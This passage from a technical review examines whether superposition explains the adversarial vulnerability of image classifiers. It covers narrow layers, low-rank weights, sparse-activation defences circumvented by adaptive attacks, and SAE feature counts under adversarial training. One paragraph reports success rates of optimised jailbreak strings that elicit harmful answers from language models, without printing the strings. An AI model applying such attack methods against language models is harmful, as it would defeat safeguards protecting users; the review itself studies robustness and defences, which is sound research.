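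| m/k | CIFAR-10: m | Overlap | Correlation | CIFAR-100: m | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The correlation falls as the layer widens, as the theory predicts. With a budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 correlation still falls, from 0.78 to 0.30. It falls from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in MLP-Mixer. The ResNet-50 results also rule out one alternative explanation, that narrow layers change the attacks by making the network less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the network's clean accuracy stayed at about 83% at every width, yet the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.38 as the layer narrowed.

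Some of the trend follows from geometry alone. In two dimensions, an attack has few possible directions, and any direction that favours the target over the source will roughly match the predicted one. For ten evenly spread classes, random directions of this kind would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6 in two dimensions, 0.5 in three, 0.3 in five and zero in ten dimensions. The measured values are higher in every case, so the attacks follow the overlaps more closely than random directions would. But a gradient attack should do better than a random one in any network, and the drop from 0.89 to 0.16 overstates how much the attacker's behaviour changes.

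The results for the widest layers differ between the two data sets. Ten vectors placed as far apart as possible have an average overlap of 0.11, close to the measured 0.12, and in that arrangement a move from one class to another leaves the scores of all the other classes unchanged. On CIFAR-100, the 100 classes could have had perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions but still had an average overlap of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.34, so lack of space did not force the overlap. The network may place related classes close together because they look alike, which would produce interference without superposition in the strict sense.

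### Which classes become neighbours

Networks trained from different random seeds developed similar patterns of overlap. Stevinson and colleagues measured this consistency on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.89 to 0.99 on the other data sets. On CIFAR-10, it was highest in the narrowest layer. In an earlier version of the experiment, similar classes such as cats and dogs were close together, and attacks transferred more often between networks with narrower layers.

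In the argmax task, correlations between inputs determined the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues think that in image networks the arrangement depends on which classes the network finds hard to tell apart. To test this, they took a ViT pretrained on about 14 million photographs, adapted it to CIFAR-10 and added the narrow layer. This network made almost no mistakes. Its classes were evenly spaced, and their order varied at random between seeds.

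If very accurate networks arrange their classes in a random order, a shared arrangement at the output cannot explain why attacks transfer between them. Any shared structure would have to be in earlier layers.

### Weight decay without a narrow layer

Training can have an effect similar to that of a narrow layer, even in a classifier built without one. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights throughout training, tends to confine activations to fewer directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 without the inserted layer and estimated the effective dimension of the models' activations as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

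| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation of profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All of these networks had 384 dimensions available. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that rank-reducing regularisation can amplify the vulnerability caused by interference, so a common training technique might make networks easier to attack.

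The correlation, however, describes the form of an attack, not how often attacks succeed, and they report no robust accuracy for these networks. The effective dimension is also a poor substitute for the width of an inserted layer. Between weight decays of 0.6 and 0.7, it drops only from 10 to 9, while the correlation jumps from 0.40 to 0.68. Nine dimensions are still enough for ten classes to keep the widely spaced arrangement in which third classes do not interfere. Yet the correlation there is higher than the 0.59 found with an inserted layer of width five. Weight decay must therefore change something besides the number of available dimensions, perhaps how evenly the classes are spaced.

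### Overlap or low rank

A narrow layer also limits the rank of the output weights to m, so low rank could explain the vulnerability without reference to features. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors, Barsbey and Birdal, with the superposition paper, develops this account. It starts from the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches an input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the total size of the weights is fixed, concentrating it in fewer directions makes each of those directions more sensitive.

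Consider a 100 × 100 matrix whose squared singular values add up to 100. If all the singular values are equal, each is 1, and no perturbation grows as it passes through the matrix. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5, and an attacker who finds one of these directions gets a fivefold amplification. Barsbey and colleagues put the general relation in the form

largest singular value ≤ [(1 − η)/(1 − β)] · (√h/r) · ‖W‖_F

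Here h is the width of the matrix, r is the number of dominant singular values, η is the share of the total that lies outside them, and β measures how unequal they are. The Frobenius norm, the last factor, measures the overall size of the weights. The bound is loose when r is small. In the example with four directions it gives 25, although no singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm, which is 10. Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower bounds with similar implications. In their experiments, compressible networks were easier to attack across several architectures and data sets, and remained so under adversarial training.

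The two accounts give the same number when features are evenly spread. If n unit vectors share m dimensions evenly, all m singular values equal √(n/m), which is also the largest change an attacker can make to one reading per unit of budget. They differ on which inputs the attacker will change, because models of equal rank can need different perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues therefore present their theory as a refinement of the low-rank account. Their image experiments do not show that the refinement adds anything about how vulnerable a network is, as opposed to what the attack looks like.

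The low-rank account also makes the weight-decay result harder to interpret. Weight decay concentrates the weights in fewer directions, which raises the bound, but it also shrinks their size, which lowers it. The bound alone doesn't predict which effect is larger.

Other researchers have treated low rank as a source of robustness. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) tested low-rank activations as a defence. Some of the attacks were made on an ordinary network, in case the low-rank structure merely hid the gradients. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues used the natural low-rank structure of images to obtain stronger certified guarantees, which are proofs that no perturbation within a set size changes the prediction (*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, 2020). In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020), ResNet-50 networks trained on low-rank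 versions of ImageNet photographs withstood PGD better as the rank fell. The same treatment did not help on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training worked better.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Barsbey and colleagues. Projecting an image or an activation vector onto a few directions removes the part of a perturbation outside those directions without amplifying the rest. A low-rank weight matrix makes a network less robust when it also amplifies the part it keeps, so rank alone is a weak guide to robustness.

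### Robust accuracy at every width

Claim 3 is that reducing superposition makes a network more robust, which cannot be tested with the profile correlation. The relevant figures come from a control experiment on CIFAR-10, in which Stevinson and colleagues tested whether a narrow layer causes vulnerability only by making the network less capable. They compared accuracy under PGD attack with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur, noise and weather effects.

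| m | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (2/255) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

As the layer narrows, accuracy on corrupted images falls with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack is low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence for a specific geometric mechanism and against a general loss of capacity. They argue that if limited capacity caused the vulnerability, robustness to corruption and robustness to attack would get worse together.

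But the same column counts against Claim 3. The average overlap fell from 0.61 at m = 2 to 0.12 at m = 10, about as low as it can go for ten classes, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Removing the overlap in the toy networks eliminated successful attacks, whereas this network still failed on 86% of images with nearly all the interference between classes at the last layer removed.

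The argument against capacity is also weaker than it looks. Accuracy on corrupted images is 85% to 87% of clean accuracy at every width, so it rises mostly because clean accuracy rises. Accuracy on attacked images is 20% of clean accuracy in the narrowest network and about 15% in the two widest. Relative to clean accuracy, a wider layer improves neither kind of robustness. The control varies only the last layer, and the 12 layers before it have the same width in all four networks. If the limited capacity of those earlier layers made the networks vulnerable, accuracy under attack would be just as flat.

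A budget that defeats every network can hide differences between them. At a smaller budget, the wider layers might have shown an advantage, and an earlier version of the experiment suggests that they can. There, Stevinson and colleagues trained a smaller ViT first, froze it, and then trained only the narrow layer and the outputs. With a budget of 0.01 the networks kept the following share of their clean accuracy:

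| m | Clean accuracy | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% |

Freezing the network helps isolate the effect of the narrow layer, because everything before that layer stays the same. When the researchers tried attacks designed for the narrow networks on the original ViT, the class scores moved in similar ways but the prediction usually stayed the same. The compression had turned harmless perturbations into harmful ones. But it had also discarded information the classifier needed, as the fall in clean accuracy shows. When a network is less confident in the right answer, a smaller perturbation is enough to change its prediction, whether or not its classes interfere.

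The two versions differ in training and in attack settings, so they don't give a single estimate of the effect. Together they suggest that narrowing the last layer of a finished network makes it easier to attack, while widening that layer in a network trained as a whole gives almost no protection. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 would allow a better test, since its clean accuracy hardly depends on the width.

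In a summary for lay readers, Stevinson and colleagues write that their findings suggest a tension between robustness and capacity. The toy networks support this, but in the jointly trained image networks, packing the classes five times more tightly lowered clean accuracy by over 30 points and barely lowered robust accuracy.

### Features before the last layer

Superposition could still be the cause, because the class vectors are only a small part of what an image network stores. Each earlier layer has 384 dimensions but may hold far more than 384 features, and widening the final layer does not separate them. It is equally possible that the remaining vulnerability is unrelated to overlap.

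To study the earlier layers, researchers first have to find the features in them, for example with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen property. In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues used SAEs with 49,152 features on the 768-dimensional layers of CLIP, a ViT trained to match images with captions. They collected 10,000 photographs that the network classified correctly until an attack with a budget of 0.02 changed the prediction. To check whether SAEs trained on ordinary images still work on attacked ones, they replaced one layer's activations at a time with the SAE's reconstruction.

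At layers 2, 5 and 8, the network still classified 99% of the clean images correctly after the SAE reconstruction replaced the activations, and the replacement corrected only 1% or 2% of the attacked images. At layer 11, it corrected 11% of the attacked images but made the network misclassify 14% of the clean ones. The reconstruction therefore preserves most of what makes the attacks work, so researchers can reasonably describe an attack as a change in SAE features.

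That would be true under almost any explanation of adversarial examples, including one based on non-robust patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues also compared the features active in clean, attacked and randomly perturbed images, in work they describe as exploratory. Evidence for superposition would also need to show that the features an attack activates are the ones whose directions overlap with those of features the perturbation changed directly.

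## Defences that force sparse activity

An attack that exploits interference changes many features slightly, so a network that ignored weak activations might resist it. Since 2018, several groups have built defences that set most of a layer's units to zero or remove most of its connections. Most of these defences predate the superposition hypothesis, but they partly test it.

### Three kinds of sparsity

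"Sparsity" has three meanings in this literature. Activation sparsity means that few of a layer's units are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights connecting units are zero. Feature sparsity, a property of the data, means that each feature is absent from most inputs.

Networks tend to pack features more tightly when the features are sparse, and in Gorton and Lewis's toy models, vulnerability rose with feature sparsity. A layer may have few active units because its features are rare, so sparse activity does not imply less overlap.

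Sparse weights don't guarantee less overlap. In a layer full of antipodal pairs, each feature has a single nonzero weight, yet it overlaps completely with its partner. Deleting weights cannot remove all the overlap while the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

### k-winners-take-all

The best-known defence based on sparse activity comes from Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They replaced the ReLU in standard image classifiers with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero:

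φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise

Because layers differ in size, k is a fixed share γ of each layer's outputs. In a convolutional layer, the k largest values are chosen from all channels and positions together. With γ = 0.1, nine values in ten become zero. Networks with so few active units learned slowly, so the group started with a larger γ and lowered it in small steps, with two rounds of training at each step.

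Xiao and colleagues designed their activation rule, which keeps only the winning units active, to defeat gradient attacks rather than to reduce interference. The output jumps whenever a change to the input alters which units win. They proved that in a wide enough layer even small changes to the input's direction do this, so an attacker who follows the gradient keeps running into jumps. Training still works because the loss, averaged over many examples, changes fairly smoothly with the weights. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the rule outperformed ReLU under every training method they tried.

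### Hidden gradients

A small example shows why forcing sparse activity can make a network look safer than it is. Suppose two units have values of 1.00 and 0.99, and the next layer computes a score by multiplying the first by 5 and the second by −5 and adding the results. With a ReLU, the score is 0.05, and a perturbation that raises the second unit by 0.02 changes it to −0.05. If the network instead keeps only the larger unit, the same perturbation changes the score from 5.00 to −5.05.

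The same perturbation reverses the sign in both networks. But in the network with one winner, the second unit does not affect the score until it overtakes the first, so the gradient does not show that raising it would help. This is gradient masking, which also occurred in very sparse toy models, but here it is deliberate.

Testing such a defence requires an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive attacks that circumvented all thirteen of the published defences tested, including k-winners-take-all.

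They first ran PGD for 400 steps, up from 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated sharply, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of each image to smooth out the jumps and find the overall slope. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255 and γ = 0.1.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original tests | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
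|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the original claim in the last row as 50.0%.)

The last row is the most damaging because adding k-winners-take-all almost completely undid the benefit of adversarial training, the standard defence. Adversarial training depends on an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples. If the activation function stops the attack from finding them, the network never learns to resist them.

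Xiao and colleagues looked for masking by making attacks on one network and transferring them to another. The transferred attacks succeeded less often than direct gradient attacks, which they took as a sign that there was no masking. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original tests did not consider an attacker who can query the network and has its training data.

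Silencing nine values in ten therefore left an ordinary network as easy to attack as before. This is evidence against the idea that blocking weak activations is enough, but we can conclude little from it about whether reducing overlap would help. The rule selects the winners after interference has entered the readings, so each winner keeps whatever the perturbation added to it. In the pentagon with an attack budget of 0.1, the attack raises the reading of feature 1 from 1 to 1.158, and silencing the other four readings does not change that.

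### Sparse coding

Sparse coding deals with overlap more directly. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied a layer in which units inhibit one another until the activity settles. The internal state uₖ of unit k changes at a rate proportional to

bₖ − Σ Gₖₙ aₙ − uₖ, summed over all other units n

Here bₖ is the dot product of the unit's weight vector with the image, aₙ is the activity of unit n, and Gₖₙ is the overlap between the weight vectors of units k and n. A unit becomes active only when its state exceeds a threshold. The sum has the same form as the interference term in the toy model, so the layer estimates the interference from its active units and subtracts it. If only feature 1 of the pentagon is present, a neighbouring feature starts with a reading of 0.31, and inhibition from feature 1 removes nearly all of it.

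Paiton and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. An ordinary unit responds equally to all images that have the same dot product with its weight vector, even those that look little like the pattern it detects. Competition between units makes the response fall as the image becomes less like that pattern. They argue that an attacker then has to make perturbations that look more like meaningful patterns, and report greater robustness in experiments.

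This competition does not cancel the toy attack, though. The attack on the pentagon makes small changes to all five features, which together move the hidden vector from v₁ to 1.158v₁. The sparsest explanation of the new vector is that feature 1 has a strength of 1.158. The layer settles on that explanation, apart from a small reduction due to the threshold, so most of the false increase remains. Sparse coding can remove interference from features it detects, but many weak features can together produce the same hidden vector as one strong feature.

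*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) tries to remove the effect of adversarial perturbations by rounding. Its front end describes each image patch using a dictionary with more entries than the patch has dimensions. It keeps the T largest coefficients and replaces each with +1 or −1, which removes slight changes to the coefficients it keeps. The classifier trains only on clean images. Rounding can provide real protection, as in Nakkiran's example of a classifier that rounds its inputs before adding them. But it also creates jumps, so a standard gradient attack can fail even when the classifier is still vulnerable.

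An experiment on audio shows that the two possibilities are hard to separate. *LCANets++* (2023) compares the accuracy under attack of an ordinary convolutional network with that of versions that have one or several competitive layers.

| Budget | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | One layer, FGSM | One layer, PGD | Several layers, FGSM | Several layers, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43.9% | 38.2% | 26.1% | 2.8% | 67.9% | 58.8% |
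| 0.016 | 19.6% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 0.5% | 41.8% | 58.5% |
| 0.02 | 10.8% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 41.7% | 57.9% |
| 0.03 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

One competitive layer made the network much easier to attack with PGD. Several layers appeared to make it far more robust, but the results showed two common signs of gradient masking. PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM at three of the four budgets, when it should do at least as much, and tripling PGD's budget barely increased the damage.

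Randomness can have a similar effect. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), units compete in small groups and the winner is partly random. The paper reports very large gains under PGD and attributes much of the robustness to the randomness. An attacker can counter randomness by averaging gradients over repeated runs, as Xiao and colleagues noted in criticising earlier defences.

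### Which defences have faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including k-winners-take-all and one based on a sparse Fourier transform, which represents an image with a few wave patterns. Athalye and colleagues had earlier attacked stochastic activation pruning, which silences units at random.

The front end of Bakiskan and colleagues and the competitive layers of Paiton and colleagues and of *LCANets++* were not among the thirteen. Nor was *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022), which uses a learning rule borrowed from neuroscience to produce a few strong activations. The robustness results for all of these come from the groups that proposed them. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) tested an older front end against an iterative attack of 1,000 steps, but only on simple data and small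 networks.

A failure under adaptive attack shows that a particular design does not work, and Tramèr and colleagues do not dismiss the underlying techniques. But the designs that independent researchers attacked did fail, so gains measured only by a defence's developers are weak evidence.

### Deleting weights

Pruning a network leaves its activation functions unchanged, so it does not create the discontinuities that defeat gradient attacks. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports that networks with sparse weights and activations resisted both L-infinity and L2 attacks better than dense ones, until they became so sparse that they lost capacity. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, combined pruning with adversarial training and also found that sparse weights improved robustness. They made a large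 network more robust by giving it weights from a small one.

Training for robustness may also produce sparsity. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that adversarial training makes weights both sparse and low-rank. Directly encouraging these two properties substantially improved robustness, but they did not fully explain the success of adversarial training.

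None of these results shows that overlap specifically is the cause. Pruning may remove features, but it also removes sensitivity to some inputs, and the L1 penalty that Guo and colleagues used shrinks the remaining weights. Either effect can reduce the damage from a perturbation, even in a network whose features are all perpendicular.

A recent version of the approach makes only the first step sparse. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) projects images onto components that each use few pixels, and tests this defence with FGSM, PGD and a related attack. The tests use MNIST and the task of telling aeroplanes from frogs, and follow the protocol of an earlier defence, a generative classifier. That classifier was another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented.

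### Training units to represent single features

Other researchers have tried to give each feature its own unit. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one property and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of representation in ResNet-18 networks trained on unlabelled images.

They made the units more monosemantic either by training the network with non-negative outputs, which made its activations sparse, or by adding a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a trained network. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them with a given share of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

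| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Monosemantic features also did better on images with Gaussian or uniform noise, on sketches and stylised pictures, and when the whole network was trained on few labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that monosemantic features are robust in a general sense, but they tested no adversarial attacks. Resistance to noise doesn't establish resistance to attacks, because in the toy model tighter packing helps an attacker without making random noise more harmful.

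Whether units are monosemantic is also not a direct measure of superposition, because polysemantic units can represent features that do not interfere. The SAE in these experiments had 2,048 entries, 256 of them active at a time, and the layer had 2,048 dimensions, so the SAE could not have given separate entries to more features than the layer had dimensions.

The group's own toy experiment addresses superposition more closely. It uses 40 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and the label is whichever feature is strongest. The network with superposition classified clean data better, but the one without it did better when 90% of the labels were wrong or noise was added to the inputs. This suggests a trade-off, since avoiding superposition at the same width meant storing fewer features.

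The accompanying theory is less convincing. It compares two ways to represent a pair of features in one dimension: keep only x₁, or store the antipodal pair as x₁ − x₂. The label depends on which feature is larger. Zhang and colleagues score each representation by

J = (distance between the class means) / (σ₀σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within the two classes. On clean data, J is 6.2 for x₁ and 10.2 for the pair. The order reverses once 25% of labels are wrong or the input noise has a standard deviation of about 0.55.

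However, J depends on the scale of the representation. Doubling every value halves J, although a linear classifier could undo the doubling by halving its weights. Dividing by the square root of σ₀σ₁ instead removes this dependence, and the antipodal pair then scores higher at every level of either kind of noise. This is expected because the sign of x₁ − x₂ determines the label exactly. The theorem therefore does not show that superposition harms classification under noise.

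Later work has not filled the gap for image classifiers. *ConwayNet* (2026) adds inhibition between neighbouring units and reports large gains under noise in shallow convolutional networks. Covering part of the image with a 10 × 10 patch changed 17.0% of its correct predictions, compared with 21.3% for the ordinary network. Neither the noise nor the patch is a small perturbation optimised against the network.

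*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into language models and tests them with optimised attacks, which are strings of text that an algorithm has chosen to elicit harmful answers. When the strings came from attacks on the unmodified models, one method's median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, and another's fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. Attacks designed against the modified models also succeeded less often than attacks on the originals. These adaptive tests are an advance on measuring noise alone. But an SAE passes on only part of a layer's activity and changes the gradients that an attack can use, so the lower success rates do not show that the models' features interfere less.

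## Counting features in adversarially trained image networks

In toy models, every group that tried adversarial training found less superposition afterwards. Gorton and Lewis studied image networks with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and concluded that the same effect occurs there. Bereska and colleagues, who also used SAEs, found that adversarial training sometimes raises the number of features in use, by up to four times in some layers.

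### Reconstruction error on ImageNet

Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 classifiers that another group had trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks, with budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the output of each of the network's four stages. One type, the TopK SAE, lets the experimenter fix how many dictionary entries can be active at once, and they set this number to 8, 16 or 32. At each setting, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks.

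Gorton and Lewis interpret lower error as less superposition because a network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and more of them are active on any one image. When feature directions are crowded, the SAE may also describe one strong feature as several others, or miss weak ones. They say they have no hypothesis for what other change could lower the error.

Each image may activate fewer features. Suppose a layer stores all its features at right angles, so it has no superposition. If an image activates 40 of them equally strongly, an SAE with 32 active entries misses 20% of the squared length of the activation vector. If the image activates only 34, the SAE misses 6%. The error falls by more than two thirds, even though the overlap between features has not changed.

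Gorton and Lewis's counts suggest that this effect could be large. They also trained SAEs that penalise total activity without fixing the number of active entries. On clean images, an average of 126 features were active at the last stage, a count that can only come from these SAEs. A TopK SAE with at most 32 entries has to leave out most of those features, so its error depends heavily on how much of the activity is in the strongest few features. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which removes differences in scale but not in how concentrated the activity is.

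An experiment on a language model supports this alternative. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same data, one of them adversarially. SAE error was 2.65% lower in the robust copy, and 26% fewer SAE features were active on a test task. Elimadi also measured, without an SAE, how quickly the variance of the activations falls off from one principal direction to the next. It fell off faster in the more robust models, so their activity was concentrated in fewer directions. This measure cannot detect superposition, because a layer never has more principal directions than dimensions. Adversarial training can therefore simplify activations in a way that should make them easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap less. Shi and colleagues also think that untested confounds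 limit what reconstruction error can show about interference.

Gorton and Lewis describe their networks as ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. *CIFS* (2021), a study of which channels attacks activate, also numbers the channels before a ResNet-18's output layer up to 512. Either the networks were not ResNet-18s or the printed widths are wrong. This does not affect the comparison between robust and ordinary networks if all of them had the same architecture. But it makes the sparsity of the SAE descriptions unclear, because 126 active features are 6% of 2,048 dimensions and 25% of 512.

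### More active features under attack

Gorton and Lewis reason that if attacks exploit interference in layer after layer, they should activate more features. They counted active SAE features on 100,000 images in each condition.

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM (one step) | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
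| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active features at the last stage, while FGSM, a one-step attack, hardly changed it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack is better at exploiting interference that has accumulated over the layers, but they don't report the budget or success rate of either attack. If FGSM changed most predictions, an attack can succeed without a rise in active features at the last stage. PGD may also keep pushing the activations long after the prediction has changed, producing patterns far from those of any natural image. Stopping PGD as soon as the prediction changes would show how much of the rise is needed to change it.

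The SAE could produce some of the extra features. It learns its dictionary from ordinary images, so an attack may add a direction that the dictionary lacks. The SAE might represent that one direction with many weakly active entries. If the layer has 512 dimensions, 351 active features amount to 69% of its width, which is too many for a sparse description to be trustworthy. An attacker can also manipulate SAE readings, but this error could occur even when the attack targets only the classifier.

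Measurements on single channels show a similar change without an SAE, so the SAE is unlikely to explain the whole effect. *CIFS* reports that in an ordinary ResNet-18, clean images mostly activated the channels that support the prediction, while attacked images amplified channels that do not. Adversarial training made the two patterns more alike, although about 150 of the 512 channels remained much more active on attacked images. These measurements don't show whether feature directions overlap, because each channel is a single unit.

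To link the extra features to interference, an experimenter would have to show that the directions of these features overlap with those of features the perturbation changed directly. Random noise of the same size would provide a baseline. Counting active features in the adversarially trained ImageNet networks would also help, because in Gorton and Lewis's robust toy models, attacked inputs activated only a few features.

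### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues measure how a network distributes its activity among features. They train an SAE on one layer, add up the activation of each dictionary entry over many inputs, and divide by the total for all entries. This gives entry i a share pᵢ. They then calculate the entropy H of the shares and the number of effective features F:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

F equals the number of entries if they all have the same share, and is close to 1 if one entry has nearly all the activity. Their measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer, and they count a value above 1 as superposition.

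A layer with two neurons can store four features as two antipodal pairs. The table shows how F depends on the features' shares when an SAE has found all four.

| Shares of total activation | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

In the third row, for example, H is 0.94 and F is e^0.94, or 2.56. The feature directions, and therefore their overlaps, are the same in every row. In the last row, F/N is below 1 even though four features still share two dimensions.

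Bereska and colleagues intentionally give rare features little weight because they want to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry the same activity without interference. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 SAE features were active, but F was only 5,600. This weighting is a drawback for studying attacks, because an attacker can exploit a feature's overlaps even if ordinary data rarely activates it.

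Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that represented 20 known features in five dimensions. Estimates of F/N from SAEs with 40 entries correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. On another synthetic task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the SAE split single features into several entries. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks measured with identical SAE settings and not treating F as a literal count.

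### Easy tasks, hard tasks and wider networks

To test the effect of adversarial training, Bereska and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with two to ten classes. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, which have only fully connected layers), small convolutional networks (CNNs) and ResNet-18s. The simplest MLPs had 8 to 512 units per hidden layer, the simplest CNNs had 8 to 64 filters per hidden layer, and the ResNet-18s ranged from a quarter to twice the standard width.

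The group trained each network against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with a fixed budget. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, with four dictionary entries per neuron, and measured F on clean and attacked images. The table shows the change in F relative to a network with ordinary training.

| Network or task | Effect of adversarial training on F |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rises, to as much as double |
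| Three classes | Rises with a budget of 0.1, then falls with 0.3 |
| Ten classes | Falls by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Falls for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Rises, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Falls by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, middle layers | Stays about the same |
| ResNet-18, last two stages | Rises to as much as four times the baseline |

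The first three rows describe general tendencies that width can override, as it did in the wide single-layer networks. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two greyscale data sets, produced larger reductions than MNIST. In ResNet-18s a quarter of the standard width, the rise in the last stages disappeared and the reduction in the early layers was weaker.

Bereska and colleagues explain these results by the ratio of a task's demands to the network's capacity. When the task is easy or the network is large, which they call the abundance regime, the network has room to add features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, it has to give up features. For ResNet-18, they suggest that attacks can easily exploit early layers with small perturbations because these layers process simple patterns, while later layers can safely add features because they represent meaning. This explanation for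 ResNet-18 is speculative because they did not examine what the added features respond to.

They also list results that this explanation does not cover. It doesn't predict the rise and fall with three classes, and some MLPs had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. F sometimes differed substantially between clean and attacked images and sometimes hardly at all. In the MLPs, F fell most in the first layer, but in the CNNs it fell most in the second.

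### What a rise in effective features means

Bereska and colleagues report changes in F as ratios to a baseline, not as values of F/N. A doubling could take F/N from 0.3 to 0.6, and neither value counts as superposition under their definition. In the most striking case, a layer's F grew fourfold. An SAE with 4N entries cannot give an F above 4N, so F in that layer must have started at N or below. The layer had no superposition by this measure before adversarial training, and the ratio does not show whether it had any afterwards.

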